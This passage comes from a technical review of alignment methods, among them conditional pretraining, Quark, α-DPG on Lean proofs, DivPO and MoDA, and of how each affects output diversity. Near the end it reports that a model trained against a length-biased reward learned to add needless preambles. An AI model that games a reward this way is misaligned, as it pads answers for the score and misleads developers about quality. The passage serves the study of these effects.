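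They compared Quark with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, using a KL penalty and the same automatic reward. In the toxicity test, each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 52 per cent of prompts with the original GPT-2, 4.4 per cent with PPO and 3.5 per cent with Quark. The table gives the proportion of distinct bigrams in this and three other tests.

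| Test | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, web prompts | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Less toxic, story prompts | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| More positive sentiment | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| More negative sentiment | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

PPO and Quark never differ by more than 0.01, including on distinct trigrams. On this evidence, labels preserve the variety of wording no better than reinforcement learning does.

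The theory also predicts a rough tie for this kind of reward. Most harmless continuations get similar toxicity scores, so the reward is almost a pass-or-fail label, and the two methods have similar targets for such labels. The gap should be larger with a graded reward for quality, which neither the toxicity tests nor the sentiment tests used.

Conditional pretraining uses fixed text and a fixed threshold, whereas Quark trains on its own samples, and its best group is always the top fifth of a collection that improves from round to round. If each round kept only the top fifth of the previous round's output, three rounds would select the top 1 in 125 of the original texts. Quark's collection also keeps earlier samples, so the condition becomes stricter more slowly than this.

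In one variant of Quark, Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group of texts. Toxicity fell further than with standard Quark, but the proportion of distinct bigrams dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that group. Removing the KL penalty instead left the proportion at 0.79, so training on the labelled worse text did more to keep the wording varied here than the penalty did.

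### Later conditional pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used labels in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as in the 2023 experiments. The researchers rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and put a warning tag at random positions in only the unsafe ones. Together with other changes to the data, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

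Their main evaluations cover harmful requests, general ability, refusals of harmless requests and the effects of later fine-tuning, but not output diversity. Diversity would also be hard to judge from their generated text because they use beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and looks for the most probable one. At each step, the program discards the half of the candidates that the model rates most likely to be followed by the warning tag, even when none of them is harmful, and keeps the most probable of the rest. Repeating a request would therefore tend to produce the same answer, even if the model had learned a broad distribution.

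The training text was partly synthetic. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages as safe educational material in twelve formats, including podcasts and lectures, which produced 100 billion tokens. Rewriting real pages keeps a wide range of subjects, but a single model's phrasing may recur throughout. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning on text from two teacher models coincided with the largest loss of diversity, so the diversity of a preferred subset with this much synthetic text should be measured separately.

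They added this material because removing the harmful pages worked poorly. When they trained only on pages with a harmfulness score of 0, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. They suggest the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material, and warn that such training risks losing factual coverage and expressivity.

Developers still use filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted harmful, sexual and personal content before pretraining. Any variety lost this way is missing from the base model too, so comparing the base model with a fine-tuned version would not reveal the loss.

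### What a toxicity score removes besides abuse

A web page from *Safety Pretraining* shows how a harm score can penalise a subject. The page is a short factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. *Safety Pretraining* treated the caption as text to be made safe and rewrote it as a conversation between a child and a parent. The opening of the new version describes lynchings as a painful part of history but mentions neither the city nor the year. If *Safety Pretraining* had used the same scores to label pages "good" or "bad" instead of rewriting them, it would have labelled this page "bad". A model writing after the "good" token would then tend to avoid this kind of history.

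The scoring rules make such cases likely. The model that rated pages also generated reasons for its scores, and the examples of these reasons include financial advice as well as terrorism. Maini and colleagues combined two classifiers and kept the higher score to miss as few unsafe pages as possible, which also gives more harmless pages high scores. When they rewrote text, they required every sentence to be safe in isolation, so a historian couldn't state a racist belief in one sentence and refute it in the next.

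In the 2023 experiments, Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored toxicity with the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on short online comments. That version's training data were designed for studying unintended bias. They acknowledge that reducing the diversity of training data can amplify social biases, citing Xu and colleagues' *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Quark used another toxicity classifier, Google's Perspective API, which Lu and colleagues say reflects some social biases that their models inherit.

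A strict threshold can turn a classifier's small bias against a dialect into a large loss of that dialect from the "good" text. Suppose that a dialect makes up 10 per cent of webtext and that the classifier gives its sentences slightly higher toxicity scores. With a lenient threshold, 97 per cent of other sentences and 90 per cent of the dialect's sentences might pass. The dialect would then make up 9.3 per cent of the "good" text, nearly its original share. With a strict threshold, 5.5 per cent of other sentences might pass but only 1 per cent of the dialect's. Its share would fall to 2 per cent, and the sentences that passed would probably be those with the fewest features of the dialect.

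An overall diversity score might barely change after this loss, because the other 90 per cent of the text is highly varied, but the loss would matter a great deal to people who use the dialect. A test would have to compare the share of each dialect or subject before and after labelling, because unigram entropy doesn't measure those shares.

### Long texts and several preferences

A preference that most sentences satisfy can still exclude most long texts. If each sentence independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing, 59 per cent of five-sentence texts pass throughout, but only 12 per cent of twenty-sentence texts do. Conditioning on the whole text passing would therefore make five-sentence texts about five times as likely, relative to twenty-sentence texts, as before.

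Real sentences aren't independent, since a crime novel has more violent sentences than a gardening guide. Suppose that each sentence passes 99 per cent of the time in half of all texts and 81 per cent of the time in the other half. The average is still 90 per cent, but now 42 per cent of twenty-sentence texts pass, compared with 12 per cent under independence. Of the texts that pass, 98 per cent come from the milder half, so nearly all of them belong to the same genres.

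Labelling each sentence separately avoids much of this. A violent chapter can contain many "good" sentences, and the model learns from them in their original context. The benefit depends on how developers use the token, because requiring every sentence to be "good" can still push a story towards milder subjects.

Combining preferences also shrinks the preferred subset. If 90 per cent of texts satisfy each of ten independent preferences, about 35 per cent satisfy all ten. If half satisfy each one, only about 0.1 per cent satisfy all ten. More texts remain when the preferences tend to agree, and almost none may remain when they conflict. For example, a developer might want answers that cite their sources and contain no personal information. Hardly any answer with a citation would pass the detector in the 2023 experiments, because it flags names, organisations and web addresses.

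Separate tokens for each preference would let users ask only for the properties they need. Rallio does this with descriptive tags. But twenty yes-or-no tags have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so the 1.95 million documents in the 2023 experiments would average fewer than two per combination, and some combinations would have none. For these, a model would have to infer what the text should look like from documents that match only some of the tags.

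### Preferences that webtext rarely satisfies

People who use an assistant want clear, expert answers, and most webtext is very different. Suppose that such answers make up one token in 100,000. Conditioning on them makes each one 100,000 times as likely and gives a KL divergence of 16.6 bits. The 2023 training set would contain about 33,000 such tokens, or 66 answers of 500 tokens each. A collection of 10 trillion tokens would contain 200,000 answers of that length.

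Two hundred thousand answers could be very diverse, so their rarity in webtext doesn't by itself make the premise false. Their diversity depends more on the number of authors and subjects than on their share of webtext. If most of the answers came from a few sites with strict editorial rules, the preferred subset would cover many facts in only a few styles. A model that imitated it faithfully would sound much the same in every answer without having collapsed.

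Lowering the threshold for the "good" label would keep variety, but only by including text that doesn't do what users want. Even the best 5 per cent of webtext by helpfulness would consist mostly of text that nobody wrote to answer a user's question.

A model may also generalise beyond its training examples. Rallio shows a conditionally trained model acting as a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot depending on its tags, although its training data contained no examples of chatbots. The variety of such a model's answers would depend on the model's concept of a helpful chatbot, not on how many helpful chatbots appear in webtext. The demonstration is a single toy example and doesn't measure diversity.

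Korbak, Bowman and Perez themselves doubted that conditional pretraining would produce an assistant like ChatGPT as efficiently as RLHF does, but they expected it to reduce the amount of RLHF that developers need. If developers still used some RLHF, the final assistant's diversity would also depend on that stage, however varied the preferred webtext was.

### Preferences for which the premise holds

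The premise is most plausible for preferences that exclude little text, such as a lenient rule against clear abuse. If 97 per cent of sentences pass, each sentence that passes becomes only about 1.03 times as likely, so acceptable text keeps almost exactly its original proportions, except for sentences the classifier rejects by mistake. Those mistakes still matter, because the rejected 3 per cent could include an entire dialect that makes up 2 per cent of webtext.

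A stricter preference can also leave a diverse subset if it restricts the form of a text and not its content. The Python style guide is mostly about layout, and a programmer can reformat almost any program to comply with it, so it excludes hardly any algorithms. Labelling each line adds to this diversity, since an untidy file can still contain many "good" lines.

Developers can treat personal information similarly if they redact it. Removing a phone number from a page about a restaurant leaves the rest of the page intact. But excluding every sentence that names a person or a place, as the 2023 labels did, removes much of history, news and biography. Whether the preferred text is diverse therefore depends more on the detector than on the preference itself.

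The only evidence on the variety of code is indirect. Korbak, Shi and colleagues gave their models up to 100 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, which rewards varied solutions as well as ability. Conditional training solved fewer problems than ordinary pretraining, and only filtering matched ordinary pretraining at 100 attempts. Conditioning on style could have reduced variety, but the test format also differed from training. The model had learned from code with a control token before nearly every line, but in the test it received one "good" token at the start and could not generate more of them.

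## Fine-tuning methods that aim at the conditional distribution

Conditional training needs a large collection of text that already contains enough of what the developer wants. A developer with only a base model and a scorer can aim at the same distribution by sampling from the model itself. Several fine-tuning methods do this, and some closely resemble reinforcement learning.

### Training on accepted samples

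In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples many answers to each prompt from the base model, discards those that fail a test, and trains on the rest with the ordinary language-modelling objective. If the test is pass or fail, the accepted answers follow the conditional distribution exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues show that training on these answers reduces the forward KL divergence, as conditional training does with labelled webtext.

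The method aims to stay faithful to the base model, and its main drawback is wasted samples. If one answer in a thousand passes, the developer needs a thousand attempts on average for each training example. The model can also overfit to the fixed pool of accepted answers. Hard prompts supply the fewest examples. With equal numbers of attempts, a problem the base model solves 90 per cent of the time supplies 90 times as many examples as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. Unless the developer reweights the prompts, most of the training goes to problems the model could already solve.

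### Conditions on a whole distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start by defining the target. The developer states some conditions, and the target is the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If the condition is that every text must be about sport, this is the conditional distribution. But a condition can also set a proportion, for example that half of the texts should mention a female character. The target is then

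p(x) ∝ base(x) · exp(λφ(x)),

where φ(x) is 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and λ is the number that makes the proportion come out right. Suppose that 20 per cent of the base model's texts mention one. The target makes each of these texts 2.5 times as likely and each of the others 0.625 times as likely, so λ is ln 4, or 1.39. Within each group, the texts keep their relative probabilities.

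Developers can therefore ask for variety in one respect and fidelity in all others. Labeling each text "good" or "bad" can't express this request, because a target such as the proportion of female characters applies across stories rather than to any single one. However, developers must name the feature in advance and estimate λ from the base model's samples, which is hard if the feature rarely occurs in them.

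Khalifa and colleagues also use an identity that separates intended change from collapse. For any distribution that meets the conditions, the KL divergence from the base model equals the target's divergence from the base model plus the distribution's divergence from the target. In the toy example with five continuations, a model that writes only A has a divergence of 0.92 from the base model. Removing E accounts for 0.11 of this, and losing B, C and D accounts for the other 0.81.

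The formula gives the relative probability of two texts but no direct way to generate one, so Khalifa and colleagues train a model to approximate the target with an algorithm called distributional policy gradient (DPG). A model writes texts, and training weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the model that wrote it. A text that the model writes half as often as it should counts double. This corrects for the extra updates that common outputs get in ordinary reinforcement learning. In experiments with GPT-2, they report better results than strong baselines, measured by fluency, diversity and closeness to the original model.

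### The choice of divergence

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) presents f-DPG, an algorithm that can minimise any of a large family of divergences, including forward and reverse KL. The choice of divergence matters only if the model can't represent the target distribution or training stops short of it.

They tried four divergences on thirteen tasks, such as banning words, reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. None was best on every task. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, often did much better than forward KL, even when they measured success by forward KL. An objective that penalises a model for losing outputs therefore does not always preserve them best in practice. The differences persisted across models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters,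 all of which are small.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) changes DPO in a similar way. In its experiments, reverse KL usually satisfied the preferences best but made the outputs less diverse.

### Correct answers in the base model's proportions

Kruszewski and colleagues apply f-DPG to problems for which a program can check the answers. Their target is the conditional distribution for correct answers:

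p(y) = base(y) · v(y) / Z

Here v(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and Z is the base model's pass rate on the problem. The α-DPG algorithm approximates this target using the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. (This α is unrelated to the α that denotes the strength of typicality bias.) The algorithm repeats the following steps.

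1. The current model writes four attempts at a problem, and the verifier checks them.
2. The program computes the probability of each attempt under the current model, π(y), and under the base model.
3. It estimates Z by averaging base(y) · v(y) / π(y) over the four attempts.
4. For each attempt it computes the ratio ρ = p(y)/π(y). The ratio is above 1 for a correct answer that the model writes too seldom, below 1 for one that it writes too often, and 0 for an incorrect answer.
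5. Each attempt gets the score min(ρ^(1−α) − 1, 10).
6. The program subtracts the average score of the other three attempts. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

The earlier example with three outputs shows how α changes the update. A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the target is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Suppose training has reached 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.10 for C, so A is eight times as likely as B instead of three times as likely, as in the target. The table gives each output's score and the average rate at which its logit changes.

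| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | −0.06 | 1.50 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| α = 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.58 | −1 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| α = 0.999 | −0.0001 | 0.0009 | −1 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Plain reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

At α = 0, training moves probability from A and C to B. At α = 0.5, both correct answers gain, but B gains faster. At α = 0.999, the update is almost plain reward maximisation, and A's lead over B keeps growing. The target hasn't changed, but the pull back towards a ratio of 3 to 1 is very weak. For correct answers, the score is then roughly (1 − α) ln ρ, so α = 0.999 acts much like a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

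Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If s is the share of the model's answers that are correct,

D = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · D(correct answers only)

The first term measures errors, and the second measures how far the correct answers are from their proper proportions. As α approaches 1, the penalty for errors grows without limit and outweighs any loss of diversity.

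In the paper's illustration, two of three answers are correct, and the target gives each of those two a probability of 0.5. One model gives each of the three answers a probability of about a third. Another gives the correct answers 0.8 and 0.1 and the wrong one 0.1. At α = 0, the even model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 compared with 0.57 for the lopsided model. At α = 0.5, the lopsided but more accurate model is closer, with a divergence of 0.58 compared with 0.75 for the even model.

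### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on Lean code, so the target preserved the proportions of a specialised model rather than those of webtext. They trained on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing.

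In the table, pass@1 measures precision and pass@256 measures coverage. The last column is the entropy, in nats, of the lemmas and theorems that the proofs use. The baselines are versions of GRPO.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55% | 86.5% | 4.1 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70% | 81.0% | 2.6 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 61% | 87.0% | 3.9 |
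| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 68% | 86.0% | 3.2 |
| GRPO with pass@k as the reward | 56% | 87.5% | 4.3 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 62% | 88.0% | 3.9 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62% | 88.5% | 3.9 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67% | 86.0% | 3.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 72% | 81.5% | 2.5 |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but the model solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems than before training. On one problem, it wrote the same proof in all sixteen attempts. With α = 0.25, the gain in reliability was about half as large, and the model solved four more problems than before training. Raising α increased precision but reduced coverage, and at 0.999 the result was close to GRPO's.

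The effect on individual problems was similar. Under GRPO and at α = 0.999, many medium-difficulty problems became easy, but some hard ones became unsolvable within the same 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, and under GRPO with the strong KL penalty, only three problems became unsolvable.

This is good evidence that maximising reward without a penalty reduces coverage and that a different objective can avoid the loss. The case for α-DPG over other remedies is weaker. At its best coverage, it solves only three more problems than GRPO with a strong penalty and two more than GRPO with pass@k as the reward, and these differences could easily be due to chance. At α = 0.9, it does about as well as GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs. The most attractive setting was α = 0.96, with a pass@1 of 70 per cent and a pass@256 of 86.0 per cent. But at α = 0.97 coverage was only 81.5 per cent, so the result at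 0.96 may be partly luck.

None of the models closely matched the target on new problems. The target contains no wrong answers, but 38 per cent of attempts failed at α = 0, which is the kind of error to expect from forward KL.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes the path training takes or because it changes the optimum for a limited model. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually during a run. If the model kept its early coverage, that would mean the path matters.

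The method needs the base model's probability for every attempt, as a KL penalty does. It is also unstable when α is 0.5 or less, unless the program caps the scores. With the cap of 10 and α = 0, a correct answer that the model writes 1,000 times too rarely gets the same score as one it writes 11 times too rarely. The evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Rewarding answers for being different

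Other methods reward variety directly and don't try to keep the base model's proportions. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, which changes how developers choose pairs of answers for DPO. From a pool of answers to each prompt, DivPO picks a rare, high-quality answer as preferred and a common, low-quality answer as rejected. The pool can be fixed or freshly sampled. The method also requires a quality score and a measure of rarity.

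*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which lets the user switch variety on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different line in the system prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The line specifies which kind of text to write, as a control token does. Unlike a "good" token, which describes a property the training text already has, a numbered role acquires its particular meaning only during training. The user leaves the line out to get a single ordinary answer.

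Each answer receives a reward for quality and a reward for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. Because only the nearest answer counts, one unusual answer doesn't raise the distance reward of five similar ones. The total reward also includes penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting. GRPO trains the model on this total.

An answer gets credit for being different only if its quality score passes a threshold. To set the threshold, a reward model scores five of the starting model's answers to each prompt before training. The threshold is the lowest of these scores plus a fraction of the gap between the mean and the highest. If the scores run from 2 to 8 with a mean of 5, and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5. An answer can therefore pass even if it is worse than the starting model's average. Above the threshold, diversity counts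 heavily because its weight was set to 100 times the weight on quality.

The title refers to a test in which each model named a shade of blue 100 times. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, named 18 different shades and the MoDA model named 40. The next table compares ten answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of general ability, with the MoDA model's roles switched off.

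| Model | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 1.8 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.9 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 73.2% |

Both methods raised diversity without lowering average accuracy. Over four fifths of MoDA's net accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which Qwen3-8B had done badly. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so these figures measure how much training can increase a narrow model's diversity, not how close the resulting model is to a pretrained one.

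The diversity scores warrant some caution because the training reward and the evaluation both rely on sentence embeddings. When the models could reason before answering, MoDA's mean distance reached 0.91, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers to different prompts. The embedding models may differ, but a distance this large suggests that some answers had little to do with the question. The drop in the NoveltyBench quality score from 4.90 to 3.39 is consistent with this.

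Examples from the version without reasoning show a milder form of the problem. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles gave six different titles, but one was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that rarely appears in such lists. When asked for Black's reply to a chess opening, one role gave a move for White.

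#### Whether the roles matter

Shorter training runs tested the parts of the method separately. Adding the role lines to Qwen3-8B without any training raised the embedding distance from 0.13 to only 0.15. Rewarding quality alone left it at 0.13. Rewarding diversity alone raised it to 0.99, but accuracy with the roles switched on fell to 11 per cent, so the method needs the quality gate.

The roles seem to matter less. The full method reached a distance of 0.26 in these runs, and a version that used "You are Role 1" for every answer reached 0.24, so most of the gain evidently came from the diversity reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports accuracy but not diversity for the model without a role line, so it doesn't show that leaving the line out returns the model to its earlier, narrower distribution.

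MoDA is closer to evenness than to fidelity, though it doesn't require all good answers to be equally likely. It takes more compute than changing a prompt. Two passes through 10,000 training prompts took about 24 hours on four H200 GPUs, and the main Qwen3-8B runs used four passes.

### Training on many valid answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models to match the distribution of answers in a dataset rather than the base model's distribution. Song (2026), in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes the method as training on diverse valid outputs. *Spectrum Tuning* reports that its models matched target distributions better than the pretrained models did, and claims to be the first method to achieve this.

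If that result holds up, the method can do more than conditioning, which keeps the base model's errors about how common each acceptable answer should be. But it requires a dataset with many valid answers to each question in realistic proportions, and training can't correct for a group of people or a kind of answer that the dataset leaves out.

### Rare answers and biased rewards

Methods that train on a model's own samples can't easily teach it answers that it almost never gives. In the Lean experiment, each problem received only about ten attempts over the whole run. A correct proof with a probability of 1 per cent would have a 90 per cent chance of never appearing, although training on other problems might raise its probability. If all four attempts in a step fail, they all score −1, the subtraction leaves zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Kruszewski and colleagues examined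 the solutions to one problem and found that all the trained models had produced proofs that were already likely under the starting model.

If a rare answer appears, a method designed for fidelity is meant to keep it rare. MoDA, DivPO and inverse probability scaling can make it more common, but only after the model has produced it. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the starting model limits the variety MoDA can reach, and suggests adding outside information through retrieval.

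A scorer that favors similar outputs narrows the target distribution itself, as does a toxicity classifier biased against a dialect, so a better training algorithm doesn't help. DivPO and MoDA also have this problem, because they don't reward a story for being unusual if it fails the quality test. Scoring proofs with Lean avoids it because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid.

MoDA's reward model likewise gave higher scores to long answers. When the researchers trained GLM-4-9B against it, the model learned to begin its answers with needless preambles. Removing these preambles afterwards raised the model's quality score on NoveltyBench by about 20 per cent.
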